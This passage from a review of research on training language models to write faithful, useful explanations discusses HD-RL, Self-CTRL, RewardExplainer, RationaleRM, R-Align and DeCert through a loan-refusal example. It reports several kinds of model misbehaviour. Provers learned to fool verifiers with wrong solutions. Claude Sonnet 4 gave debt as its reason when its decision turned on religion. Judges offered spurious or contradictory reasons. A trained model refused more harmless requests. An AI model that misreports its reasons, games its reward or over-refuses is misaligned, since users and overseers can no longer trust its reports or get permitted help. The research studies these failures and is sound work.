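Shu and colleagues then tested the trained model's hints on 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 unseen posts. They randomly assigned each participant hints from one of four models trained with different rewards or preferences. The table gives the participants' accuracy, adjusted for post difficulty and differences between people, with 95% intervals in brackets.

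| What the model trained on | Human-written posts | AI-written posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human decisions (HD-RL) | 66.6% (62.8–70.1) | 60.7% (56.6–64.6) | 63.7% |
| Simulated decisions of a language model | 61.8% (57.0–66.4) | 48.2% (43.3–53.1) | 55.1% |
| Whether the model's own verdict was correct | 61.0% (55.8–65.9) | 48.1% (42.7–53.6) | 54.6% |
| A language model's preferences between hints | 57.6% (53.5–61.7) | 44.3% (40.1–48.5) | 51.0% |

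HD-RL's overall interval is 60.4% to 66.8%, and the runner-up's is 50.9% to 59.2%. A lead of almost nine points is good evidence that the choice of reward matters. The improvement from 51.3% to 63.7% is less informative, because the 51.3% comes from the earlier phase, which had different participants, posts and hint-writing models. No group in the trial saw posts without hints or with hints from the untrained model. Shu and colleagues also don't report what accuracy the simulator predicted for the trained hints, so we can't tell how much of the simulated gain carried over to people.

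The group sizes are another concern because they ranged from 119 to 230 participants, a difference that random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce. The difference is harmless if the chances were unequal by design, but if more people left some groups than others before making a decision, those who stayed may not be comparable across groups.

The model trained on the outcome reward gave correct verdicts 85.7% of the time, but people who saw its hints were still right only 54.6% of the time. For one AI-written post, in which a student pleaded for help with building a computer processor, its hint was to look for "emotional vulnerability and personal stakes", which sounds like a reason to think that a person wrote the post. The HD-RL model's hint for the same post pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers".

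That example also suggests that HD-RL's success may have come from label leakage. Words like "balanced" and "calibrated" point to a machine author, so the model may have learned to convey a verdict by its choice of words. In the first phase, people correctly identified AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the hint stressed machine-like features, and 37.3% of the time when it stressed human ones. Participants could thus do well by reading the tone of the hint and ignoring the post. Shu and colleagues could check this by showing people the hints alone.

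If only accuracy mattered, it would be simpler to show people the 85.7%-accurate model's verdicts and tell people to follow them. Withholding the verdict makes sense if people are supposed to catch the model's mistakes or learn to judge posts themselves, but the trial didn't measure either.

A bank could not apply HD-RL directly to its old loan files, because the method needs decisions that people made after seeing an explanation, and the loan officers made theirs without one. The method also needs a standard for which decisions were right. If the bank used the officers' own decisions as the standard, it would train the model to steer new officers toward the old officers' choices, including unfair ones. Repayment would be a better standard, but the bank has no repayment data for applicants it refused.

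### Letting models stand in for people

Collecting 21,263 decisions from people takes time, so the runner-up in the trial used decisions made by language models instead. Shu and colleagues repeated their procedure with Qwen 3.6 as the participant, and the new simulator predicted Qwen's decisions very accurately. But Qwen was right 76.4% of the time with the original hints, compared with 51.3% for people. As with Poché and colleagues' readers, the decisions of a reader that can already do the task give little information about which hints would help someone who can't.

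Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, also rely on language models, but try to correct for the difference. They explain the decisions of game-playing programs and the answers of language models to exam questions. The model that writes the explanations sees the situation but not the decision. Several other models then read the situation and the explanation, and assign a probability to each possible decision. Yang and colleagues say they aim to capture the variety in people's judgements of explanations, but the judgement they reward is about which decision the explanation points to, not how much anyone likes it.

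They don't use these probabilities as the reward directly. Instead they train a *rectified flow*, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, here into sets of scores for the possible decisions. With *z*<sub>0</sub> for the noise and *z*<sub>1</sub> for the scores from one of the reader models, the network φ minimizes

$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert (z_1-z_0)-\varphi(t,z_t\mid c,y)\big\rVert^2,\qquad z_t=t\,z_1+(1-t)\,z_0$$

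where *c* is the situation, *y* is the explanation, and *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the scores). The network learns which direction to move in at each point on the straight line between the two. Once trained, it produces a different set of scores from each random start, which is meant to reflect how different readers might judge the same explanation. The reward is the average score of the actual decision.

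Each sentence also earns a reward for how much it changes the reader's prediction. Suppose a reader gives "refuse" a probability of 0.50 from the loan form alone. The sentence about repayments and missed payments raises this to 0.90, and the sentence about a further loan going unpaid raises it to 0.95, so the two sentences earn 0.40 and 0.05. A sentence about Mondays would earn nothing. This helps training identify the useful part of a long explanation, but a sentence that simply announced the refusal would also earn a lot.

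Replacing the flow with the reader models' own scores lowered performance by 6.9% to 12.4%, so the flow does contribute. The case for using it as a substitute for people is weaker. Yang and colleagues prove that it stays close to people's judgements if the reader models' errors resemble certain kinds of random noise, such as noise from a bell curve centered on zero. Shu and colleagues' results suggest that the errors can be systematic, since Qwen was far better than people at the task. Averaging more samples won't remove a consistent difference like that. The reward also uses only the average of the samples, so an explanation that divides readers can earn the same reward as one that moderately helps them all.

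### What people like and what helps them

Most training from human feedback rewards answers people prefer. Shu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for explanations meant to support decisions. They cite two studies by Buçinca and colleagues. In one, people's ratings of trust and preference didn't predict how well they performed with different styles of explanation. In the other, the design that helped people most got the least favorable ratings.

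Their own trial supports this only indirectly. The model trained on preferences came last, but those preferences came from a language model, which picked the hint it judged more useful from each pair. For AI-written posts, 83.6% of the hints it chose pointed to human features. People might have chosen differently, and no group in the trial saw hints from a model trained on human preferences.

Kirchner and colleagues tried something similar with a verifier in place of a judge. They rewarded the prover for high scores whether or not its solution was correct, and it often learned to produce wrong solutions that scored well. Repeated rounds made the verifier harder to fool, but in a small pilot, people did not clearly get better at checking the solutions.

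However, the explanations people like can also be the ones that help them. In Yang and colleagues' evaluation, the explanations that let people predict decisions most accurately also got the best ratings for logic, practical usefulness and clarity. People can also rate explanations when nobody knows the right decision. Some readers have no decision to make. An applicant who receives a refusal letter already knows the outcome and wants to understand it, so making the outcome predictable would be the wrong thing to reward.

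Rewarding correct decisions seems the better choice when readers have a real decision to make and the right answer eventually becomes known, as it does for a loan officer. But, like simulatability, this reward doesn't check whether the explanation's facts are correct. Ratings by people who compare the explanation with the file would be a sensible separate check, even where they are a poor reward.

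### Weak readers, strong readers and readers that change

A weak reader needs a clear explanation, but it is also easier to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tried verifiers of several sizes, measured by the computing power used to train them. The game worked similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive filler. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have made training work at both extremes.

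They also attacked the verifiers with new provers trained only to deceive. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. A verifier ten times smaller remained vulnerable for several rounds. The best reader is therefore probably just capable enough to follow a good argument and recognize a bad one. For loans, the form alone predicts most decisions, so the bank might have to hide part of the form from the reader.

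Explanations written for a weak student can still help a stronger one. Cetin and colleagues used their small teacher's explanations to train a student with 32 billion parameters, and its average score rose from 53.2% to 73.2%. Training it on DeepSeek-R1's explanations instead gave 71.5%. They also report that the rewards barely changed when they swapped one small student for another.

Training the reader along with the writer lets the reader adapt to the writer's tricks, but the two can then develop a code, as Lei and colleagues' word selector and predictor could have done with commas. In the first round of Kirchner and colleagues' game, the helpful and deceptive solutions differed so much in style that a tiny classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. A verifier trained on them could learn to recognize the style instead of checking the argument. By the last round, the styles had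 become hard to distinguish. When the reward instead put fitting the assigned role, helpful or deceptive, ahead of getting a high score, the styles stayed distinct throughout, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

Cetin and colleagues kept their student fixed and didn't test training it together with the teacher. Shu and colleagues also kept their simulator fixed. A fixed reader can't develop a code with the model that writes the explanations, but its predictions may become less reliable as the explanations change. The simulator learned from hints by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, and Qwen's hints could move further from those with every training step. Kirchner and colleagues updated their verifier between rounds. Shu and colleagues could do the same with the simulator, and the 7,455 decisions from their trial would be good data to start with.

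## Rewarding explanations that predict the model's own behaviour

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's decision and still misreport why the model made it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cited debt as the reason for refusing an applicant when the decision depended on the applicant's religion. Rewarding explanations for helping readers predict decisions would encourage explanations like this.

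Comparing the explanation with the model's other decisions would expose the problem. A researcher can change one detail of the application and have the model decide again, as many times as needed, without human annotation. Cutting an explanation short and checking whether the decision changes tests whether the model uses the text, not whether the text is accurate. A reward based on comparing explanations with decisions concerns only the model's reasons, not the loan officers'.

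### Changing the application

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well a reader who has the explanation predicts the model's decisions on changed versions of the case. With *e* for the explanation, *x′*<sub>i</sub> for the changed cases, *R* for the reader's prediction and *M* for the model's actual decision, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[R(x'_i,e)=M(x'_i)\big]$$

Suppose we delete the three missed payments from the loan application, change nothing else, and the model now approves it. Of the explanations in the table, only the one based on the missed payments would have led a reader to expect this. The table also includes two other changes.

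| Explanation for the refusal | No missed payments | Repayments halved | Sent on a Tuesday | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | approve | refuse | refuse | 3 of 3 |
| Size of repayments | refuse | approve | refuse | 1 of 3 |
| Sent in on a Monday | refuse | refuse | approve | 1 of 3 |
| "The standard for approval" | refuse | refuse | refuse | 2 of 3 |
| *Model's actual decision* | *approve* | *refuse* | *refuse* | |

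A reader given the explanation about "the standard" guesses "refuse" every time and gets two right, the same as a reader given no explanation. If we subtract the accuracy without an explanation, as Mayne and colleagues do, this explanation scores zero. Scores also depend on which changes we make. If we had changed only the date, every explanation except the Monday one would have had a perfect score.

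### Training the rule, the behavior or both

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model by rewarding agreement between its explanations and its behavior. The explanations are general rules rather than reasons for single decisions. They ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, how it handles a category of requests, such as those that could elicit hate speech, and separately give it a request from that category. Before training, the model wrote a rule against promoting discrimination, but it offered to help when a user asked it to check university applicants' statements for signs that minority candidates might struggle with "traditional values".

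Each training step works as follows.

1. The model writes eight candidate rules for the category and eight candidate responses to the request. It doesn't see the responses when it writes the rules, or the rules when it writes the responses.
2. A jury scores each rule against the model's most probable response, and each response against the model's most probable rule.
3. Training uses these scores as the rewards in a version of GRPO.

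The jury is the starting model under eight different instructions. Four tell it to favor a moral outlook, such as maximizing well-being or upholding duties, and four tell it to reject one. Each juror answers whether the response complies with the rule, and the reward is the average over jurors of

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

The idea is that jurors will disagree if a rule is vague, such as "be respectful", but all reach the same verdict if it is precise. Pres and colleagues originally wanted each juror to predict the response from the rule, which would have been closer to simulatability, but the jurors' probabilities varied too little to train on. They consider this the method's biggest limitation.

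A weight λ determines what training changes:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{behavior}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{explanation}}$$

With λ = 0, training changes only the rules, so they come to describe what the model already does. With λ = 1, it changes only the responses, so the model learns to follow the rules it writes. With λ = 0.5, it changes both. A model could be perfectly consistent by writing rules to refuse every request and then refusing them all. Whenever training changes the responses, Pres and colleagues therefore also reward the model for engaging with requests that the rule doesn't forbid.

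### How well it worked

A simpler experiment avoids the jury. Pres and colleagues taught the model to produce strings of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 of the coins, the model also learned to state that probability. They then used Self-CTRL to train its statements about 40 others. If the model had produced *h* heads and *t* tails, stating a probability *p* earned

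$$\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}$$

For 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 and stating 0.3 earns −0.95. Self-CTRL didn't use the last ten coins, but the model's statements about them improved too. Their R² against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 means every statement is exact and 0 means they are no better than stating the average every time. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins from one training run are a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can learn to report its own habits without anyone telling it what they are.

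The main test for refusals used 400 borderline requests written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini predicted whether the trained model would refuse each one, with and without seeing the model's rule. The table gives Mayne and colleagues' score, which is the share of the possible improvement in these predictions that the rule achieved. It also shows how often the model refused new requests that its rule implied it would refuse, and how often it complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

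| What training changed | Improvement from the rule | Refused as the rule implied | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9% | 36% | 15% |
| Rules only | 81% | 92% | below 15% |
| Both | 66% | 91% | 3.5% |
| Responses only | −29% | 62% | 0.5% |

Gemini predicted about 73% of the decisions without a rule, so an improvement of 81% means it predicted about 95% with one. Training only the responses made the model safer, but its rules stayed vague and its behavior became easier to predict without them. It also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1–3%. Pres and colleagues call this shift small, but it could matter to users whose reasonable requests the model refuses.

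The rise from 36% to 92% is weaker evidence because Gemini wrote those requests to fit each model's rules, so the test changed when the rules did. For example, after training, the rule about existential risks prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and the matching test request was for a way to engineer a highly lethal virus. Many models would refuse that request whatever their rules were. The 400 borderline requests were the same for every model, so they allow a fairer comparison.

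Some of the new rules also became consistent with the model's behaviour by forbidding very little. In the example about university applicants, training only the rules produced a rule against giving suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. The model still agreed to look at the applicants' statements, and the share of jurors who found its response compliant rose from none to all. A reader would correctly predict from the new rule that the model would help. But the jurors accepted this rule despite instructions to reject any that was irrelevant to the request. Similarly, a bank's model could claim that it refuses applicants who forge signatures, which is consistent with every loan it gives to an honest applicant.

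The data therefore need to include decisions on both sides of a rule. Qwen3-8B, another small open model, complied with almost every training request, so the jury could rarely test when the model's rules called for a refusal. Training made those rules only slightly more useful. A bank would have less trouble, since its files contain both approvals and refusals.

### A rule that is easy to predict

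Pres and colleagues give an example of a rule that would make a model's behavior very easy to predict: "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". The rule would be useless as a policy, because the model would refuse a historian's question about the bombing of Dresden but help someone make nerve gas. They argue that the explanation would still be valuable if it were true, because it would show developers where the model refuses too much and where it refuses too little.

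That seems right for an explanation meant for auditors, but it matters whether training changes the rules or the responses. Training the rules would reward the model for disclosing this policy, whereas training the responses would reward it for following the policy. Somebody should therefore check that a rule is good before training a model to obey it. Pres and colleagues also warn that their method could discourage effective behavior that is hard to put into words. A loan model that weighs twenty facts sensibly might score worse than one that refuses everyone who has missed a payment.

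### Learning from influential words

Researchers can also find out by experiment what influenced a decision and train the model to report it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blank out each word of an input in turn and measure how much the model's confidence in its original prediction falls:

$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

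Here *ŷ* is the prediction and *x*<sub>−w</sub> is the input without the word *w*. The word whose removal causes the largest fall becomes the target explanation, and the model learns to give that word when asked for the most important one. The model learns by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but no person writes the explanations.

Suppose the loan model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90. Removing the missed payments lowers this to 0.60, removing the debt lowers it to 0.75, and removing the date leaves it unchanged. The influences are 0.30, 0.15 and 0, so the target explanation is "missed payments". However, the model would still refuse in all three cases. Doi and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if deleting what it names reverses the decision, so this explanation would fail their test.

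Their scores therefore look low. They trained two sizes of Tulu-2, an instruction-following version of Meta's Llama 2. On short social-media posts that the model labeled positive or negative, 12% of the smaller model's one-word explanations were faithful before training and 30% afterwards. In a sample of 1,000 training examples, only 34% of the target explanations were faithful. With two labels, this is roughly the highest score possible, because if deleting any single word reverses the prediction, deleting the most influential one should too. The trained model's 30% was therefore close to the limit. Training the smaller model on the correct labels instead gave a score of 13%.

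The improvement carried over to some new situations. When the smaller model could name several words, its score rose from 22% to 45%. After training on the posts, the larger model improved by 7 points at explaining its decisions about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4 points at explaining how it sorted news by topic. Doi and colleagues also had the model explain itself by copying the text with the key word blanked out, or by editing the text to reverse its own prediction. These two styles carried over poorly to new tasks, but on the posts, a model that had learned to name the important word also got better at both styles.

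Training sometimes did harm. The faithfulness of the smaller model's one-word explanations of its news decisions fell from 25% to 20% after training on that task. After training on one style of explanation, its accuracy at sorting news fell from 75% to 53%, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy. If training changes the decisions this much, the new explanations describe a different model from the one people wanted explained.

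Doi and colleagues checked whether the model had learned a fixed trick. Its faithful explanations cited words such as "not" and "hate" for the posts, and "Iraq" and "Google" for the news. They take this as a sign of a more general ability. But most people would choose similar words, so the model may have learned what usually matters in each task without learning anything about itself. Training a different model on the same explanations would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

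### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared explainer models trained to report the results of experiments on a target model, which was left unchanged. One of the explainers was a copy of the target.

In one experiment, the target answers multiple-choice questions that end with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and, if so, to what. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen without this training was right only 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted any change, although removing the hint changed about half of the answers. It would therefore have been a poor source of information about cues it relied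 on but did not mention.

The other experiments examine the target's internal activity, because two different processes can lead to the same decisions. While the target processes "Paris is the capital of", Li and colleagues replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's next word will change, for example from "France" to "Italy". The copy of Qwen was right 64.0% of the time, and Llama was right 54.1% of the time.

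They also trained explainers to describe *features*, patterns of internal activity that respond to particular content, such as the names of cities. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, an explainer copied from it scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, and a Qwen explainer scored 70.3. The existing descriptions were often poor, and only about 28 of 100 answers that scored zero were clear mistakes by the explainer.

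Li and colleagues' results support the claim that similar models explain each other well, which is weaker than their conclusion that models have privileged access to their own workings. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as its own copy did, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned relative did much better than its copy (57.1 against 43.5).

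The experiment with hints has an even simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can find out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama has different knowledge and makes different mistakes, so its answers predict Qwen's less well. This advantage is a good practical reason to have a model explain itself, but it doesn't show that the model can observe its own reasoning. The experiments on internal activity are harder to explain this way, although a copy still has an advantage there because it represents information the same way the target does.

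Self-explanation also needed relatively few examples. Trained on 0.8% of the available features, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure.

### Explaining the scores of a reward model

The same approach works for other programs that a researcher can rerun. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which learns from people's preferences to score each reply but doesn't give reasons. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to explain the scores.

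1. The explainer reads two replies to the same question, along with which one scored higher. It proposes features of the text that might account for the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity".
2. Another language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited replies. A feature passes if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
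4. The explainer trains with DPO to prefer features that passed over features that did not.

For loans, this would mean adding missed payments to an approved application and deleting them from a refused one.

The explainer first learned from examples generated by GPT-4o. At that stage, 25% to 40% of its features passed both tests, depending on the models involved. After DPO, 38% to 48% passed, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. DPO consistently raised the pass rate, but most features still failed at least one test, even though any change in the right direction counted as a success. If the edits had moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the features would have passed.

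He and colleagues also report that another model could pick out the higher-scoring reply from a single feature 82% to 92% of the time. This is less impressive, because the explainer already knew which reply had scored higher. The edits provide the evidence that Wang found missing from such systems.

That evidence depends on each edit changing only one thing. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the proposed feature was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring reply was muddled and suggested at one point that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit made the reply both more direct and clearer about the facts.

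He and his colleagues then used the explanations to improve the reward models. They looked for features that passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with people, and found habits such as favoring padded or pompous replies. Training one reward model against these habits raised its accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for only a small part of the gain.

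### Accurate explanations of bad decisions

In one of He and colleagues' examples, an explanation passes these tests even though the decision it explains is a bad one. The task was to solve 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, and the answer is −1. One reply worked through numbered steps to reach 24, and the reward model scored it 4.8. The other gave only the answer 4 and scored 2.4. The explainer attributed the difference to the step-by-step working. Adding steps to the short reply raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. The explanation seems faithful, but the reward model gave wrong working a higher score because it was neatly set out.

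A loan model that refused applicants because of their district could likewise earn full reward for an explanation that cited the district. An auditor would find that explanation useful, but the reward does not train the model to change how it decides.

The reward also covers only the changes that someone tests. Pres and colleagues caution that their method may miss rare behavior, and they did not try requests designed to expose inconsistencies. If nobody changes the district on the loan form, an explanation that cites missed payments could pass every test even though the model decided some cases by district.

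Changing one detail at a time can also be misleading. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has either heavy repayments or missed payments, and our applicant has both. The model will still refuse if we delete only the missed payments or halve only the repayments, so neither would seem to matter. We would have to change both at once to see their effect. Even a form with ten yes-or-no facts allows 1,023 combinations of changes.

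## Checking the argument, with and without a person's reasons

Another way to score an explanation is to check whether its facts are true, whether it covers what matters, and whether its conclusion follows. Most research on this concerns models that judge chatbot replies, because there are many records of which reply people preferred but few of why.

A *generative reward model* reads a question and two replies, writes an explanation, and says which reply is better. Developers can use its verdicts as the reward when they train a chatbot. They usually train this model with an outcome reward based on the recorded preferences. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a poor explanation can earn this reward as easily as it could for loans.

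Some researchers add a comparison between the judge's reasons and a reference explanation. Others argue that a good explanation may differ from the reference, so they add a check of the argument without using a reference.

### Matching a person's reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences for which experts wrote reasons. They had GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points, each about something specific in the replies, and drop vague remarks such as "The response is perfectly helpful." Their test set has 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each.

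Another language model compares the judge's reasons with the experts' and gives each pair a score *s*<sub>ij</sub> from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). Each reason can count only once, so a single sweeping remark can't match several of the experts' points. The measure, *rationale consistency*, is

$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

where *N* is the number of comparisons, |*R*<sub>h</sub>| is the number of points the experts made, and π is a way of pairing them with the judge's reasons. In other words, it is the average share of the experts' points that the judge also makes. In the tests, every judge had to give the same number of reasons, for instance five.

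OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one comparison, a user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for something called Tips. Both models correctly rejected a reply that left out the name and exceeded the limit. o3 pointed out both faults and matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised the other reply's emoji and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

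Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which seems too strong. The phrase usually describes a model that hides its aims, whereas o3-mini gave worse reasons than the experts. The best of the 19 models they tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

Their training method, RationaleRM, multiplies a score for the reasons by the outcome reward:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}\times\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P_k\,m_k$$

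Here *m*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge's *k*-th reason matches one of the experts' and 0 otherwise, and *P*<sub>k</sub> is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match. Suppose a loan officer gave two reasons for refusing a loan, the size of the repayments and the missed payments. A model that refuses and lists Monday, then the repayments, then the missed payments would earn (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58. If it moved Monday to the end, it would earn 1. If it approved the loan, it would earn 0 whatever reasons it gave.

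A bad reason at the end of the list therefore does not lower the reward, and an extra reason that happens to match raises it. This favors long lists that begin with the best reasons and then include everything else. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of reasons in their tests but not in training.

### What rewarding the reasons changed

The table gives rationale consistency with this reward and with the outcome reward alone, on HelpSteer3 and on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons with different annotators.

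| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Outcome and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The judge earned almost the same outcome reward whether or not Wang and colleagues also rewarded its reasons, but training on the outcome reward alone made those reasons less like the experts'. The share that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reasons were rewarded as well, that share fell to 0.05%. Some of this fall may be because Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep only the points about problems and errors from the experts' comments, so praise would seldom match anything.

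The judge improved much less on creative writing, scoring 1.4 points above the starting model compared with 12.1 on HelpSteer3. It may have mostly learned what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention. It still scored 8.5 points higher on creative writing than the judge trained on outcomes alone, so rewarding the reasons at least prevented the decline seen in that judge.

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts. For a judge with 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, rose from 76.8% with the outcome reward alone to 82.9%. For one with 30 billion, it rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. Wang and colleagues then used the larger judges to train a chatbot. It scored 69.1% for creative writing with the new judge and 62.0% with the outcome-only judge. On a set of hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margins of error.

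Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own explanations, as one would expect when the reward doesn't depend on the verdict. They mention this result only briefly and give no figures. Multiplying the two rewards fixes the problem by requiring both the reasons and the verdict to match the records, but it doesn't check that the verdict follows from the reasons. A judge could learn what experts usually object to, separately learn which reply they usually prefer, and earn the full reward without connecting the two.

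### Letting a model write the reference

Few datasets contain experts' reasons, so *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to write most of its reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges the comments of three reviewers into one explanation. For datasets that record only preferences, it is given the preferred reply's label and explains why that reply won.

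Their check is stricter than RationaleRM's but requires less. Another model finds the decisive point in the reference and checks whether the judge's explanation also makes it. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and the explanation passes, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a failing explanation *spurious correctness*. In their example, a user who froze during a presentation gets one comforting reply and one clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the comforting reply, but explains that it did so because the reply uses bullet points.

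On HelpSteer3, training a 14-billion-parameter judge on outcomes alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of its correct verdicts that were spurious from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the spurious share to 29.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, outcome training hardly changed the spurious share on HelpSteer3 (45.8% before, 44.6% after), while R-Align lowered it to 34.6%.

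Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same chatbot, Qwen3-8B, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Its average before training was 53.9.

| How they trained the judge | Chatbot's average with the 8B judge | With the 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

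Training the judge on outcomes barely changed the chatbot's score, while R-Align raised it by about two points. The table has no margins of error, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the gain appears with both judges.

They also argue that a judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how good a chatbot it will produce. RRM-32B, another generative reward model, was about as accurate as the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 were spurious, and the chatbot trained with it got much worse over time. Across the judges they tried, the chatbot's average score had a correlation of only 0.37 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 0.95 with the share of verdicts that were both correct and well explained.

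The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the six judges in the table, the correlations work out at about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still does better, and it would have given a reason not to use RRM-32B, but six or seven judges are too few to establish that accuracy is a poor guide in general.

The references may also be unreliable. Gemini's explanation of a preference that people recorded is only a guess at their reasons, like an annotator's explanation of someone else's label. If the bank refused an applicant because of the district, Gemini would probably give a more acceptable reason from the file, and training would then reward a model for agreeing with that reason.

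### Checking the argument without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object that agreement with a reference explanation doesn't show that the reasons given support the verdict. An explanation can resemble the reference yet contain false claims, or differ from it and still be valid. Their method, DeCert, treats the explanation as a certificate for the verdict. It breaks the explanation into claims, records which claims rest on which others, and computes three scores.

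*Soundness* measures whether the claims hold up. A verifier estimates how well the evidence supports each claim and how well the claim follows from its premises, and multiplies the two to get ν<sub>j</sub>. A conclusion shouldn't be more reliable than what it rests on, so the validity of claim *j* is the lowest ν among that claim and all the claims beneath it:

$$q_j=\min_{h\,\in\,\{j\}\,\cup\,\text{premises of }j}\nu_h$$

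An evaluation policy lists the criteria for the decision and gives each a weight ω<sub>k</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1. For each criterion, DeCert sets *s*<sub>k</sub> to the lowest *q* among the explanation's claims about it, or to 1 if there are none. It then raises each *s*<sub>k</sub> to the power ω<sub>k</sub> and multiplies the results to get soundness.

*Coverage* measures whether the explanation deals with the important issues. A language model reads the two replies, but not the explanation or the verdict, and lists up to six issues with an importance ρ from 1 to 3. DeCert matches issues to claims one to one. With *m*<sub>t</sub> for how well the matched claim addresses issue *t* and *q*<sub>t</sub> for that claim's validity, coverage is

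$$S_{\text{cov}}=\frac{\sum_t \rho_t\,m_t\,q_t}{\sum_t \rho_t}$$

*Decision support* measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. For a loan refusal, let each criterion have a value from −1 (favors approving) to +1 (favors refusing), and let *L*<sub>k</sub> be the lowest value compatible with the verified claims. Then

$$S_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\sum_k\omega_k L_k\Big)$$

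If the explanation doesn't mention a criterion, DeCert sets *L*<sub>k</sub> to −1, which treats the criterion as counting against the refusal. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three.

### Scoring the loan explanations

Suppose the bank's policy gives affordability a weight of 0.5, the applicant's payment record 0.3 and job security 0.2. The verifier gives full scores to the claims that repayments take half of the applicant's income and that the applicant missed three payments. It gives 0.8 to the inference from these claims to "a further loan would probably go unpaid". The soundness of the debt explanation is then 0.8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 0.89.

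The model that lists the issues outputs three: the repayments (importance 3), the missed payments (2), and a total debt equal to 14 months' income (1). The explanation covers the first two, so its coverage is 5/6, or 0.83. Affordability and the payment record both favor refusing, but the explanation doesn't mention job security, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. This gives a decision support of 0.80.

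| Explanation for the refusal | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
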